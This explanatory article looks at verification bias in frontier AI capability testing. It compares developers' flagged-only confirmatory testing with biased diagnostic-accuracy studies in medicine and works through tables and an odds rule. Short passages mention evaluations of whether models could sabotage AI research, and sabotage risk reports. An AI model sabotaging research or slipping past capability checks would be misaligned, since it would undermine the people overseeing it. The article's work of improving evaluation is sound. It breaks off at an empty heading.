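# Verification bias when only flagged AI models receive confirmatory capability testing

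## What is verification bias, and how can it arise in testing AI models?

Verification bias is an error in a test's measured accuracy that arises when researchers establish the true answer mainly for the cases the test flagged, then calculate its accuracy from those cases alone. Medical statisticians first described it in studies where patients who tested positive went on to have a biopsy or an angiogram and patients who tested negative did not. Companies that build large AI models can make the same error when they test those models for dangerous capabilities.

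The testing has two stages. First, the developer runs a proxy benchmark on every model. This is a cheap, usually automated test whose score stands in for a capability that nobody can measure quickly, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A model is flagged if it reaches a score the developer set in advance, and unflagged otherwise. The developer then uses a slower, more expensive confirmatory test to determine whether a model has the capability. In the simplest version of the procedure, only flagged models get this second test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for assessing severe risks, has both stages under other names. The first uses automated "scalable evaluations" with preset "indicative thresholds", and the second uses "deep dives" that may include laboratory studies or probing by human experts.

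A developer may not run the second stage on every model because confirmatory tests can be expensive and slow. One such test is the uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without access to AI models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an uplift trial between June and August 2025, with 153 novices doing biology in a physical laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the trial's cost at $1.9 million; one of its researchers helped to run the trial. The laboratory work lasted eight weeks, and the whole project took a team of four more than a year. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way.

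Money is probably the smaller part of the explanation. By METR's figures, two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million to make, so the trial's cost was in the same range. But a benchmark can be run again on the next model, while a new trial needs new participants and another couple of months. METR says the main shortage is skilled staff. It proposes perhaps two trials a year to validate the benchmarks, which would cover every model in between. OpenAI gives a similar reason for testing in two stages, saying that it now releases models more often and its routine tests have to keep up.

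Verification bias matters because a model's score and its capability may not always go together. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance at the laboratory bench. The 2025 trial gives this some support. OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet METR reports that novices with AI did not do significantly better across the three core laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. Running the trial revealed this mismatch between a high score and little effect. If only high scorers go on to laboratory testing, that testing can't reveal the opposite mismatch, a model with a low score that helps people a good deal.

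### The two-by-two table

Models fall into four groups, depending on whether the proxy benchmark flags them and whether they actually have the capability. In an invented population of 200 model versions, counting successive releases and fine-tuned variants separately, the benchmark flags 40, of which 24 have the capability. Of the 160 unflagged versions, 8 have it.

| | Has the capability | Lacks the capability | Total |
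|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Unflagged | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

The 8 are the missed models, the benchmark's false negatives. The 16 are its false alarms.

This table gives four standard measures of the benchmark's accuracy, which *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) defines. Two use the column totals. Sensitivity is the share of models with the capability that are flagged (24/32, or 75%), and specificity is the share of models without the capability that are not flagged (152/168, or 90.5%). The other two use the row totals. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged models that have the capability (24/40, or 60%), and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged models that lack it (152/160, or 95%).

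A low score is fairly good evidence of safety, but it does not rule out the capability. In the whole population, 32 of 200 models (16%) have the capability, compared with 5% of the unflagged models.

Computer scientists call positive predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall". OpenAI's framework aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall" in detecting whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Calculating precision requires only the top row of the table, but calculating recall also requires the number of missed models.

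Now suppose that the developer confirms all 40 flagged models and none of the others.

| | Has the capability | Lacks the capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Unflagged | ? | ? | 160 |
| Total | ? | ? | 200 |

The developer still knows that there are 160 unflagged models, but not how many of them have the capability. Those two cells of the table are unknown, and so are both column totals, which are the denominators of sensitivity and specificity. The developer can't calculate sensitivity, specificity or the negative predictive value, but can still calculate the positive predictive value, which is 60%.

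So far, the developer's data are incomplete but not biased. The bias arises when someone drops the 160 unflagged models and computes accuracy from only the 40 flagged ones. Every model confirmed to have the capability is then one that the benchmark flagged, so sensitivity looks perfect. No unflagged model remains to count as a correct negative, so specificity falls to zero. Testing a few unflagged models reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The verification fraction is the share of each group that receives the confirmatory test. As long as this fraction is higher among flagged models and the benchmark score alone determines which models are tested, the sensitivity estimate will be too high and the specificity estimate too low.

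Kohn and colleagues give an extreme example from paediatrics. In a study of 1,366 children who had all undergone an appendectomy, pain in the lower right abdomen was reported to be 96% sensitive and 5% specific for appendicitis. Those figures make the pain look useless as a sign, since it was about as common in the children without appendicitis as in those with it. But children without that pain seldom have the operation, so the figures mostly reflected how surgeons choose whom to operate on.

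The predictive values are less vulnerable to this bias. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) explains that they stay correct when the decision to verify depends only on the test result, because each is calculated only from cases with the same result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) adds that they become biased when other information about the patient influences who gets the confirmatory test. An AI developer could easily break this condition by running the confirmatory test only on flagged models that had also worried its staff for some other reason. Those models would no longer be typical of the flagged ones, so the 60% figure would change.

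### Judging a model and judging the benchmark

A developer can use the two stages to decide what to do about one model, or pool the results from many models to estimate how good the benchmark is. When the aim is to decide about one model, confirming only flagged models is ordinary triage and involves no statistical error. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company had concluded, from internal evaluations and expert assessments, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. That conclusion rested on evidence about Astra, so it did not depend on how many other models the same evaluations might have missed.

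Screening for prostate cancer works the same way. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein, exceeds a set value such as 4 ng/ml (Cronin and Vickers, 2008, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*). That rule may be sensible for individual patients, but it leaves a large gap in the data on the blood test's accuracy, because there is little information on whether the men below 4 ng/ml have cancer.

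The bias still affects decisions about individual models through low scores. Under OpenAI's framework, when a model's results stay below the indicative thresholds, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) likewise uses a first assessment to rule out some scenarios before a deeper one begins. METR observes that companies could until recently rely on biology benchmarks in this way, because models still did worse than experts on them.

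Whether such trust is justified depends on the bottom row of the table. If only flagged models have had the confirmatory test, the benchmark will have flagged every model confirmed to be dangerous, whether none, 8 or 80 of the 160 unflagged models have the capability. A developer therefore can't justify the trust by citing that record.

### Where the idea comes from

The error has two common names. Alonzo credits "work-up bias" to Ransohoff and Feinstein in 1978 (a workup is the series of examinations a doctor orders after a first finding) and "verification bias" to Begg and Greenes in 1983. Begg and Greenes also formalized the problem, using Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability, to estimate the first test's sensitivity and specificity in the whole group from the patients who had received the confirmatory test. Their method assumes that the decision to verify depends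 only on recorded information, and it requires that some patients who tested negative were also verified.

Medical researchers were slow to notice verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* describes several literature surveys. In one, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias the investigators had not recognised. Another survey found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. Unequal verification still happens, though authors now sometimes report it. In *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing*, a study of hospital patients tested for hidden blood in the stool, 71% of those with a positive result underwent endoscopy, compared with 29% of those with a negative result. The authors applied the Begg and Greenes correction.

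### Partial and differential verification

Everything so far concerns partial verification, in which some cases receive no confirmatory test. De Groot and colleagues show that this is often unavoidable in medicine. When doctors use a PET scan to look for the spread of oesophageal cancer, they can biopsy only the bright spots, so they have nothing to biopsy when the scan is clean. In other cases the obstacle is ethical, as with invasive angiography for patients who almost certainly do not have a blood clot in the lung. Neither obstacle has a close counterpart in AI. Evaluators can run an uplift trial on an unflagged model as readily as on a flagged one, and are limited instead by time, staff and money.

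In differential verification, every case is checked, but the kind of check depends on the first result. Kohn and colleagues give the example of a study of 958 adults with elbow injuries, which tested whether being unable to straighten the arm is a good sign of a fracture. All 647 patients who could not straighten the arm had an X-ray. Only 58 of the 311 who could straighten it were X-rayed, and 2 of those 58 (about 3%) had a fracture. The other 253 received clinical follow-up, which found problems in 3 (about 1%). If the 58 X-rayed patients were typical of those who could straighten the arm, follow-up missed about six fractures. Each would have been counted as a correct negative, making both sensitivity and specificity look better than they are. Differential verification can also make both look worse than they are, when a disease becomes detectable only during the follow-up period.

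An AI developer would be in the same position if it sent flagged models to an uplift trial but gave unflagged ones only a short expert review, or only watched them for misuse after release. Suppose that, in the population of 200, the short review catches 2 of the 8 missed models and raises no false alarms. The developer records the other 6 as lacking the capability. Measured sensitivity is then 24/26, or 92%, when the true figure is 75%. Specificity barely changes, from 90.5% to 90.8%. The negative predictive value rises from 95% to 98.8%, so the developer believes about one in 80 unflagged models has the capability, when the true rate is one in 20.

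This version is harder to spot than partial verification because the table has a number in every cell. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting the benchmark's accuracy separately for each confirmatory test, which at least shows readers that the two rows rest on different evidence.

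## Do AI developers confirm only the models their benchmarks flag?

Developers do not strictly limit confirmatory testing to flagged models. Of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, only Microsoft now has a written rule that requires closer testing of flagged models and ends testing for the rest. The other three leave room to test unflagged models, and Google has closely examined one. Some flagged models never get a conclusive test because the developer adds safeguards as a precaution instead. Later versions and fine-tuned variants of a model the developer has already assessed are the least likely to be tested closely.

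### The written rules

Microsoft begins with what it calls a leading indicator assessment, a set of benchmarks for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, that it regards as precursors of dangerous ones. "Any model demonstrating frontier capabilities" then gets a deeper assessment, in which Microsoft tests for the dangerous capability itself and tries to get the model's best performance by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Microsoft wants this work "targeted at only those models that warrant deeper inspection".

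Microsoft repeats the screen at several points during training, before release and at least every six months. Repeating it will catch a model whose score has gone up, but not one whose general scores poorly predict what it can do in a laboratory or on a computer network. Microsoft plans to move the screen towards direct tests of the dangerous capabilities as those tests mature, which should help.

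The set of benchmarks also changes over time. Microsoft includes a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, so a record pooled over several years would mix flags from different tests. Microsoft also screens a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning used more than a third as much computing power as the base model. A model fine-tuned with less computing power gets no new score, so it does not appear in the two-by-two table, although Microsoft's general AI governance programme still applies to it.

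Every model that OpenAI's framework covers goes through the automated tests before release, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards straight away. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can close the case. It can also order a deep dive, which is appropriate when the group "needs additional evidence in order to make a recommendation". Whether a model gets this confirmatory test therefore depends on the group's own uncertainty, so a flagged model may never get one and an unflagged model could.

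OpenAI also wants "periodic deeper dives that validate those scalable evaluations". Fully validating them would require testing some models that scored low, but the framework has no rule for including any. It covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", so someone must notice the increase first. This version of the framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying its definition of critical cyber capability in August 2026.

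Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google carries out a risk assessment for the first release of every new frontier model. The assessment centres on "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold. When a model reaches one, Google analyses how close the model is to the capability threshold, with help from internal and outside experts as needed. A later version of the same model gets a new assessment only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google checks for these with routine benchmarks in areas such as coding, reasoning and languages. A later version can therefore miss the dangerous-capability tests because its scores on routine benchmarks barely changed.

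Google updated this framework to version 3.1 in April 2026. The new version adds "tracked capability levels" in some domains to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to a note of that date in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). These levels could give Google a reason to examine weaker models more closely.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its rule the most. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had the plainest flagged-only rule of the four. The company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. If it was not, "no further testing is necessary", though a designated officer could order an assessment anyway. A model met the standard in one of two ways:

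- Its results on automated tests in risky domains had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would improve them.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had tested comprehensively, so small gains could accumulate across releases. Suppose that three releases in a row each improve on the one before by the equivalent of 1.7 times the compute. None is notably more capable than its immediate predecessor, but the third crosses the threshold because the combined gain is equivalent to about 4.9 times the compute (1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7). The six-month trigger depends on elapsed time, so it could prompt comprehensive testing of a model whose benchmark score had hardly changed.

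Anthropic used a separate screen for the automation of AI research. It treated a model as below both of its research thresholds if the model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. It planned to start testing for the thresholds themselves by the time a model could do those tasks.

In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0, which replaced the "notably more capable" test with regular reporting. Version 3.4 (2026), the latest of four smaller revisions since then, took effect on 8 July. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, whatever their scores, and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any it has publicly analysed.

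So a model's score no longer determines whether Anthropic covers it, but may still determine how thoroughly. The policy lets Anthropic analyse similar models as a group and does not fix in advance which evaluations the company will run. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than sixty pages on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend), of which about one covers "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2".

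These rules make selection more complicated than in the simple case. An estimate of the accuracy of Google's cyber benchmark, for example, would have to account for two selections. Routine benchmark results help determine which later versions are given the cyber benchmark, and those results then help determine which versions get expert analysis. General ability and dangerous ability probably rise together, so the estimate most likely errs in the usual direction, with sensitivity too high and specificity too low. But OpenAI's advisory group can also order a test for reasons not reflected in any score, as Anthropic's officer could under version 2.2. Such choices can bias even the positive predictive value.

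### What followed the published flags

Google and OpenAI have published enough detail to trace five flags from the first result to a final judgement. Four are in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The fifth concerns Astra, if OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out critical capabilities counts as a flag.

| Model | Capability | First result | Final judgement |
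|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyberattacks | Alert threshold reached | Capability threshold not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyberattacks | Alert threshold reached | Capability threshold not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Alert threshold reached, then "could not rule out" | Capability threshold not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Cyberattacks | Alert threshold reached | Capability threshold not reached |
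| Astra | Cyberattacks (Critical level) | "Cannot rule out" | Capability threshold reached |

Gemini 3 Pro's cyber result is the best documented. Google's benchmark included 12 hard challenges, each covering a single step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Google gave the model at least ten attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it above the alert threshold. Google then tested it on 13 newer challenges that simulate whole multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that it was below the capability threshold.

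The second test here was a harder benchmark, not a trial with human attackers. Google had commissioned it because it expected the old benchmark to become too easy for newer models. Google gives less detail about the weapons flag on Deep Think, saying that its "subsequent analysis" changed the finding from "could not rule out" to "not met".

With its announcement of 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and said that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test the model. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold, the higher of its two capability thresholds. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems,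 without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that day, but had said that only a group of testers would have its advanced cybersecurity functions at first.

One flag in five was therefore correct, but a positive predictive value of 20% would mean very little. The flags come from two companies with different tests and thresholds. OpenAI's flag also came later in the process than Google's, since it already drew on expert assessments. Of Google's four flags, none was correct. Those four cases are not independent, because they involve only three models from the same family, one of them counted twice. Even if they were independent, they would be compatible with a true value as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level.

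A low figure wouldn't necessarily be a fault, either, because Google designs its alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach the capability threshold before the next assessment. An alert is supposed to come while the current model is still below that threshold. A fairer test would be whether a model reached the threshold by the next assessment. In cyber, none had by the time Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, so the Gemini 2.5 alerts were early by that standard too.

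### Safeguards without a finding

Developers sometimes act before confirming that a model has reached a capability threshold. When Google can't rule out that a model has reached one, it labels the model accordingly and adds matching safeguards. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", even without a formal decision. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it could not show otherwise. The company expected that it might do so for a substantial period, with models that it could not show were close to the threshold but could not rule out either.

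This is a sensible way to decide about one model. If the safeguards are affordable and the harm would be severe, there is little reason to delay a release for months to learn whether they were necessary. But it weakens the record of how well the benchmark works. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the follow-up assessment after such a decision was meant to check that the model did not need the next, stricter level of safeguards, not whether it had really needed the level already applied. That second question could stay open indefinitely.

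OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models show how hard these cases are to classify. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers a flagship called Sol, a cheaper model called Terra and a small, fast one called Luna. OpenAI was "treating" all three as High, the threshold below Critical, in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It ruled out Critical in cybersecurity after Sol and Terra failed to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without help. But "treating" a model as High is not quite the same as finding that it is. A month later, OpenAI described Sol as "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold" in cybersecurity. An outsider can't tell from these two phrases whether OpenAI confirmed that Sol had reached High or treated it as High as a precaution.

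The invented population of 200 model versions illustrates how much this can matter. Suppose that closer analysis clears 12 of the 16 false alarms. The developer can't rule out the capability in the other 28 flagged versions, so it adds safeguards to them and tests no further. The only flags it has settled are the 12 negatives, so its records show only false alarms and no model with the capability, although 24 of the flagged versions have it. If the developer instead counts the 28 precautions as positives, the positive predictive value comes out at 28/40, or 70%, when the true figure is 60%.

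Anthropic's recent decisions on automated research are even harder to fit into a table. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. So it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

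Anthropic has since replaced that threshold with a broader one, which the company can meet if AI-driven research doubles the pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the outside reviewer METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible, contrary to Anthropic's negative finding, that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and other unpublished data, and most negative findings don't get this kind of outside review.

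Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based the decision on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the declaration, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But a table with one entry per model cannot show that a company has crossed a threshold when none of its models has.

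### Close examination without a flag

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under a strict flagged-only rule, Google would have assessed the model no further, but it also drew on open-ended questions, experts' attempts to extract dangerous help in all four areas, and tests by outside groups. Google concluded that the model mostly saved people time and left out the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need, but it still kept safeguards in place.

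This is evidence about an unflagged model, but not the strongest kind. Google also considered early results from an outside laboratory trial, but its participants had used other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody tested Gemini 3 Pro itself in a laboratory. Google ran its full set of weapons evaluations on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It did only limited extra testing on the final version because its routine benchmarks showed no material change between the two. Treating the result as a confirmed negative would count a weaker check as a full one, which risks the error of differential verification.

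Whether Gemini 3 Pro was a low scorer is also debatable. It did notably better than Deep Think, which had reached the weapons alert, on one set of questions about planning DNA cloning. On a virology troubleshooting test, Google found no statistically significant change. Between the two models, Google had revised its framework to focus more directly on expected real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger an alert under the new version. There may be good reasons for the revision, but a model can now go unflagged with scores that might have earned it a flag a few months earlier. An accuracy figure that pools the two periods would therefore mix two cut-offs.

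Google handled other capabilities differently in the same report, and didn't always save expensive experiments with people for the second stage. Its first-stage test for harmful manipulation was an experiment with 610 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot while others read flashcards with arguments on the same topic. The results were far below the alert threshold.

For AI research, Google relied much more heavily on a benchmark. It used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that each take a human engineer several hours. Gemini 3 Pro scored well below the alert threshold. From that, Google concluded that the model could not automate the work of Google's research teams or yet speed up AI progress substantially. Outside testers examined the model in this area, but they tested whether it could sabotage research, not whether it could speed research up.

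Google argues that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model that does badly even on that part is unlikely to make much difference to the whole. It reasons similarly about multiple-choice biology questions, which it believes test knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. This may well be right, but it amounts to claiming that the benchmark's sensitivity is high. A record of only flagged models can't support that claim, so the argument has to depend on what is known about the tasks.

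### When no model has the capability

In the invented population, a developer that confirmed only the flagged models would calculate a misleading sensitivity of 24/24. Google cannot calculate even a misleading figure from its four flags, because it has not confirmed the capability in any of those cases. Its fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. This is different from 0%, which would mean that the benchmark missed every capable model, and from 100%.

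Testing the unflagged models may not solve this. Suppose the developer raises the capability threshold so high that none of the 200 versions reaches it, while the benchmark still flags the same 40.

| | Confirming only the 40 flagged versions | Confirming all 200 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 0/40 = 0% | 0/40 = 0% |
| Negative predictive value | 0/0, no estimate | 160/160 = 100% |
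| Specificity | 0/40 = 0% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Sensitivity | 0/0, no estimate | 0/0, no estimate |

Running confirmatory tests on every model, flagged or not, corrects the estimate of the benchmark's specificity and provides a negative predictive value. But the developer still can't tell how the benchmark would respond to a capable model, because none of the models tested was capable.

If one of the 160 unflagged versions did have the capability, the benchmark would have missed the only capable version, and its sensitivity in this population would be 0/1, or 0%. A developer that confirmed only the flagged versions would have the same data as before, so it could not tell whether no version had the capability or the benchmark had missed one that did. In Google's cyber case the first explanation is more likely, because the models that reached the alert were among its strongest and still fell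 short. But the data on flagged versions alone don't establish this.

The first confirmed model doesn't help much in estimating sensitivity. With Astra, OpenAI could in principle report a sensitivity of 1/1, or 100%, at the Critical level. But if only flagged models get closer testing, the figure would be 100% however many models the benchmarks missed.

A developer could get some information sooner by checking its benchmark against a lower capability level that some of its models have already reached. OpenAI's High threshold might work, as might the tracked capability levels that Flynn and colleagues describe, provided the developer confirmed which models had reached them and included some models that scored low on the benchmark. The result would apply only to the lower level. A benchmark of single attack steps might identify nearly every model that can help a moderately skilled hacker, yet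 be of little use for identifying which ones can break into a well-defended network alone.

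## How wrong do a benchmark's sensitivity and specificity become?

The size of the error depends on how much more often the developer confirms flagged models than unflagged ones. In the extreme case, the developer confirms only the 40 flagged versions in the invented population and gets a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. The true values are 75% and 90.5%. Most readers would suspect a mistake if they saw a specificity of zero. If the developer also tests a few unflagged versions, the figures look more plausible but are still badly wrong.

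Suppose the developer picks 20 of the 160 unflagged versions at random and finds that one has the capability. This is the expected number, since 5% of the unflagged versions have it.

| Confirmed versions only | Has the capability | Lacks the capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Unflagged | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 35 | 60 |

Statisticians call accuracy figures "naive" when they are calculated from the confirmed cases alone, without adjustment. Here the naive sensitivity is 24/25, or 96%, and the naive specificity is 19/35, or 54%. The benchmark appears to miss one in 25 capable versions but really misses one in four, and it appears to flag nearly half of the harmless versions but really flags fewer than one in ten.

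### The odds rule

The error follows a simple rule if we express sensitivity and specificity as odds. In the whole population, the odds of sensitivity are the number of capable models flagged for each one missed, which is 24/8, or 3. The odds of specificity are the number of harmless models left unflagged for each one flagged, which is 152/16, or 9.5. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the proportion, so odds of 3 correspond to a sensitivity of 3/4, or 75%.

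Let *a* be the number of flagged models with the capability, *b* the number of flagged models without it, *c* the number of missed models and *d* the number of correct negatives. The developer confirms a fraction *f* of the flagged models and a fraction *g* of the unflagged ones, choosing at random within each group. On average, the confirmed models then include *fa*, *fb*, *gc* and *gd* of the four kinds, so:

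- naive odds of sensitivity = *fa*/*gc* = (*a*/*c*) × (*f*/*g*)
- naive odds of specificity = *gd*/*fb* = (*d*/*b*) ÷ (*f*/*g*)

The ratio of the two verification fractions, *f*/*g*, therefore multiplies the odds of sensitivity and divides the odds of specificity. In the example, the developer confirms every flagged version and one in eight of the others, so the ratio is 8. The odds of sensitivity rise from 3 to 24, which gives a sensitivity of 96%. The odds of specificity fall from 9.5 to about 1.19, which gives a specificity of 54%.

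This table applies the rule to different amounts of testing, assuming that the developer always confirms all 40 flagged versions.

| Unflagged versions confirmed | Ratio of verification fractions | Naive sensitivity | Naive specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 100% | 0% |
| 8 | 20 | 98% | 32% |
| 20 | 8 | 96% | 54% |
| 40 | 4 | 92% | 70% |
| 80 | 2 | 86% | 83% |
| 160 | 1 | 75% | 90.5% |

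Even after testing half of the unflagged versions, the developer would overstate sensitivity by 11 percentage points. The table also shows that expanding testing from 8 unflagged versions to 80 would lower naive sensitivity from 98% to 86%, making the benchmark look worse even though only the testing had changed.

The bias depends on the ratio, not the amount of testing. Confirming 20 of the 40 flagged versions and 10 of the 160 unflagged ones also gives a ratio of 8 and therefore the same bias. Confirming 5 flagged and 20 unflagged versions gives a ratio of 1 and no verification bias, although so few tests would leave both estimates very imprecise. This rule holds only on average. A random 20 of the unflagged versions has about a one in three chance of including none of the 8 missed models, and naive sensitivity would then be 100% again.

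The same ratio distorts a poor benchmark's sensitivity more than a good one's. With a ratio of 8, a true sensitivity of 95% becomes 99%, 50% becomes 89%, and 20% becomes 67%. Naive sensitivities therefore bunch near the top of the scale, so a benchmark that misses half of the capable models can look almost as good as one that misses hardly any.

### What the bias leaves alone

The predictive values among the 60 confirmed versions are still 60% (24/40) and 95% (19/20), because only the flag determined which versions were confirmed.

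The product of the two odds doesn't change either, since one is multiplied by the ratio and the other divided by it. Statisticians call this product, *ad*/*bc*, the diagnostic odds ratio. It measures how many times higher the odds of having the capability are for a flagged model than for an unflagged one. It is 28.5 both in the whole population (3 × 9.5) and among the 60 confirmed versions (24 × 19/16).

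The odds ratio shows whether a flag carries any information. Suppose a benchmark flags 40 of 200 versions at random, and 40 of the 200 have the capability. It flags 8 of those 40, so its true sensitivity is 20%. If the developer runs confirmatory tests on all the flagged versions and 20 of the others, naive sensitivity is 8/12, or 67%. But the benchmark also appears to flag 67% of the harmless versions, so its odds ratio is 1, which means that a flag carries no information about whether a version has the capability.

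This example contradicts a claim in a review for the US government. *PCA3 Testing for the Diagnosis and Management of Prostate Cancer* (Bradley, Palomaki and Gutman, 2013) states that there is no bias if cancer is equally common above and below a test's cut-off, even when biopsy rates differ. That is true of the odds ratio, but not of sensitivity or specificity.

A developer can't calculate the odds ratio without testing some unflagged models, and the ratio doesn't distinguish a benchmark that misses many capable models from one that raises many false alarms.

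### How large the error is in medicine

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which doctors scan 500 patients for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Correction lowers the sensitivity from a naive 91% to 57% and raises the specificity from a naive 58% to 91%. The naive figures make the scan look good at finding cancer and mediocre at clearing healthy people, when the opposite is true. The odds ratio is 14 both before and after correction.

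Real studies show errors of similar size. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Doctors performed angiography on 30% of patients with a positive scan but only 3.5% of those with a negative one. Alonzo describes a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had a stress ultrasound of the heart. Doctors then performed angiography on 62.5% of those who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative.

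In both studies, the corrected figures are estimates, because nobody knows the true state of the unchecked patients. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) had better data, because reviewers read every patient's chart, flagged or not. The study tested an algorithm that searches health records for signs that breast cancer has returned. Among 2,503 patients, the algorithm's true sensitivity for recurrence within three years was 63% and its true specificity was 97%. If the reviewers had read all the flagged charts but only a random 125 of the others, and an analyst had pooled the results without adjustment, then by the odds rule sensitivity would have come out at about 97% and specificity at about 64%.

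| Test | Ratio of verification fractions | Sensitivity: naive, then corrected or true | Specificity: naive, then corrected or true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer scan (invented) | 7.5 | 91%, 57% | 58%, 91% |
| Heart scan | 8.6 | 97.5%, 82% | 14%, 59% |
| Heart ultrasound under stress | 9.1 | 74%, 24% | 65%, 94% |
| Breast cancer algorithm | 18.9 | 97%, 63% | 64%, 97% |

The two heart tests have almost the same ratio, yet correction lowers sensitivity by 16 points in one and 50 in the other. Verification bias can inflate sensitivity more when the true sensitivity is low. But the corrected sensitivity of 24% for the ultrasound test is probably too low. Of the 28 patients who had angiography after a negative result, 15 had the disease. If those 28 were typical, more than half of all patients with a negative result had the disease. It's more likely that doctors chose patients for angiography who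 worried them for other reasons.

Tang and colleagues also measured the bias in 162 simulated scenarios, in which they knew every patient's true state. On average, the naive figures overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points and understated specificity by 38. The sensitivity error was smaller partly because the simulated tests had a true sensitivity of about 80% or 90%, which left little room for overstatement. It can still be the more serious error. If a benchmark's sensitivity appears to be 96% but is really 75%, the benchmark appears to miss 4% of the models that have the capability when it actually misses 25%.

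### The prostate studies

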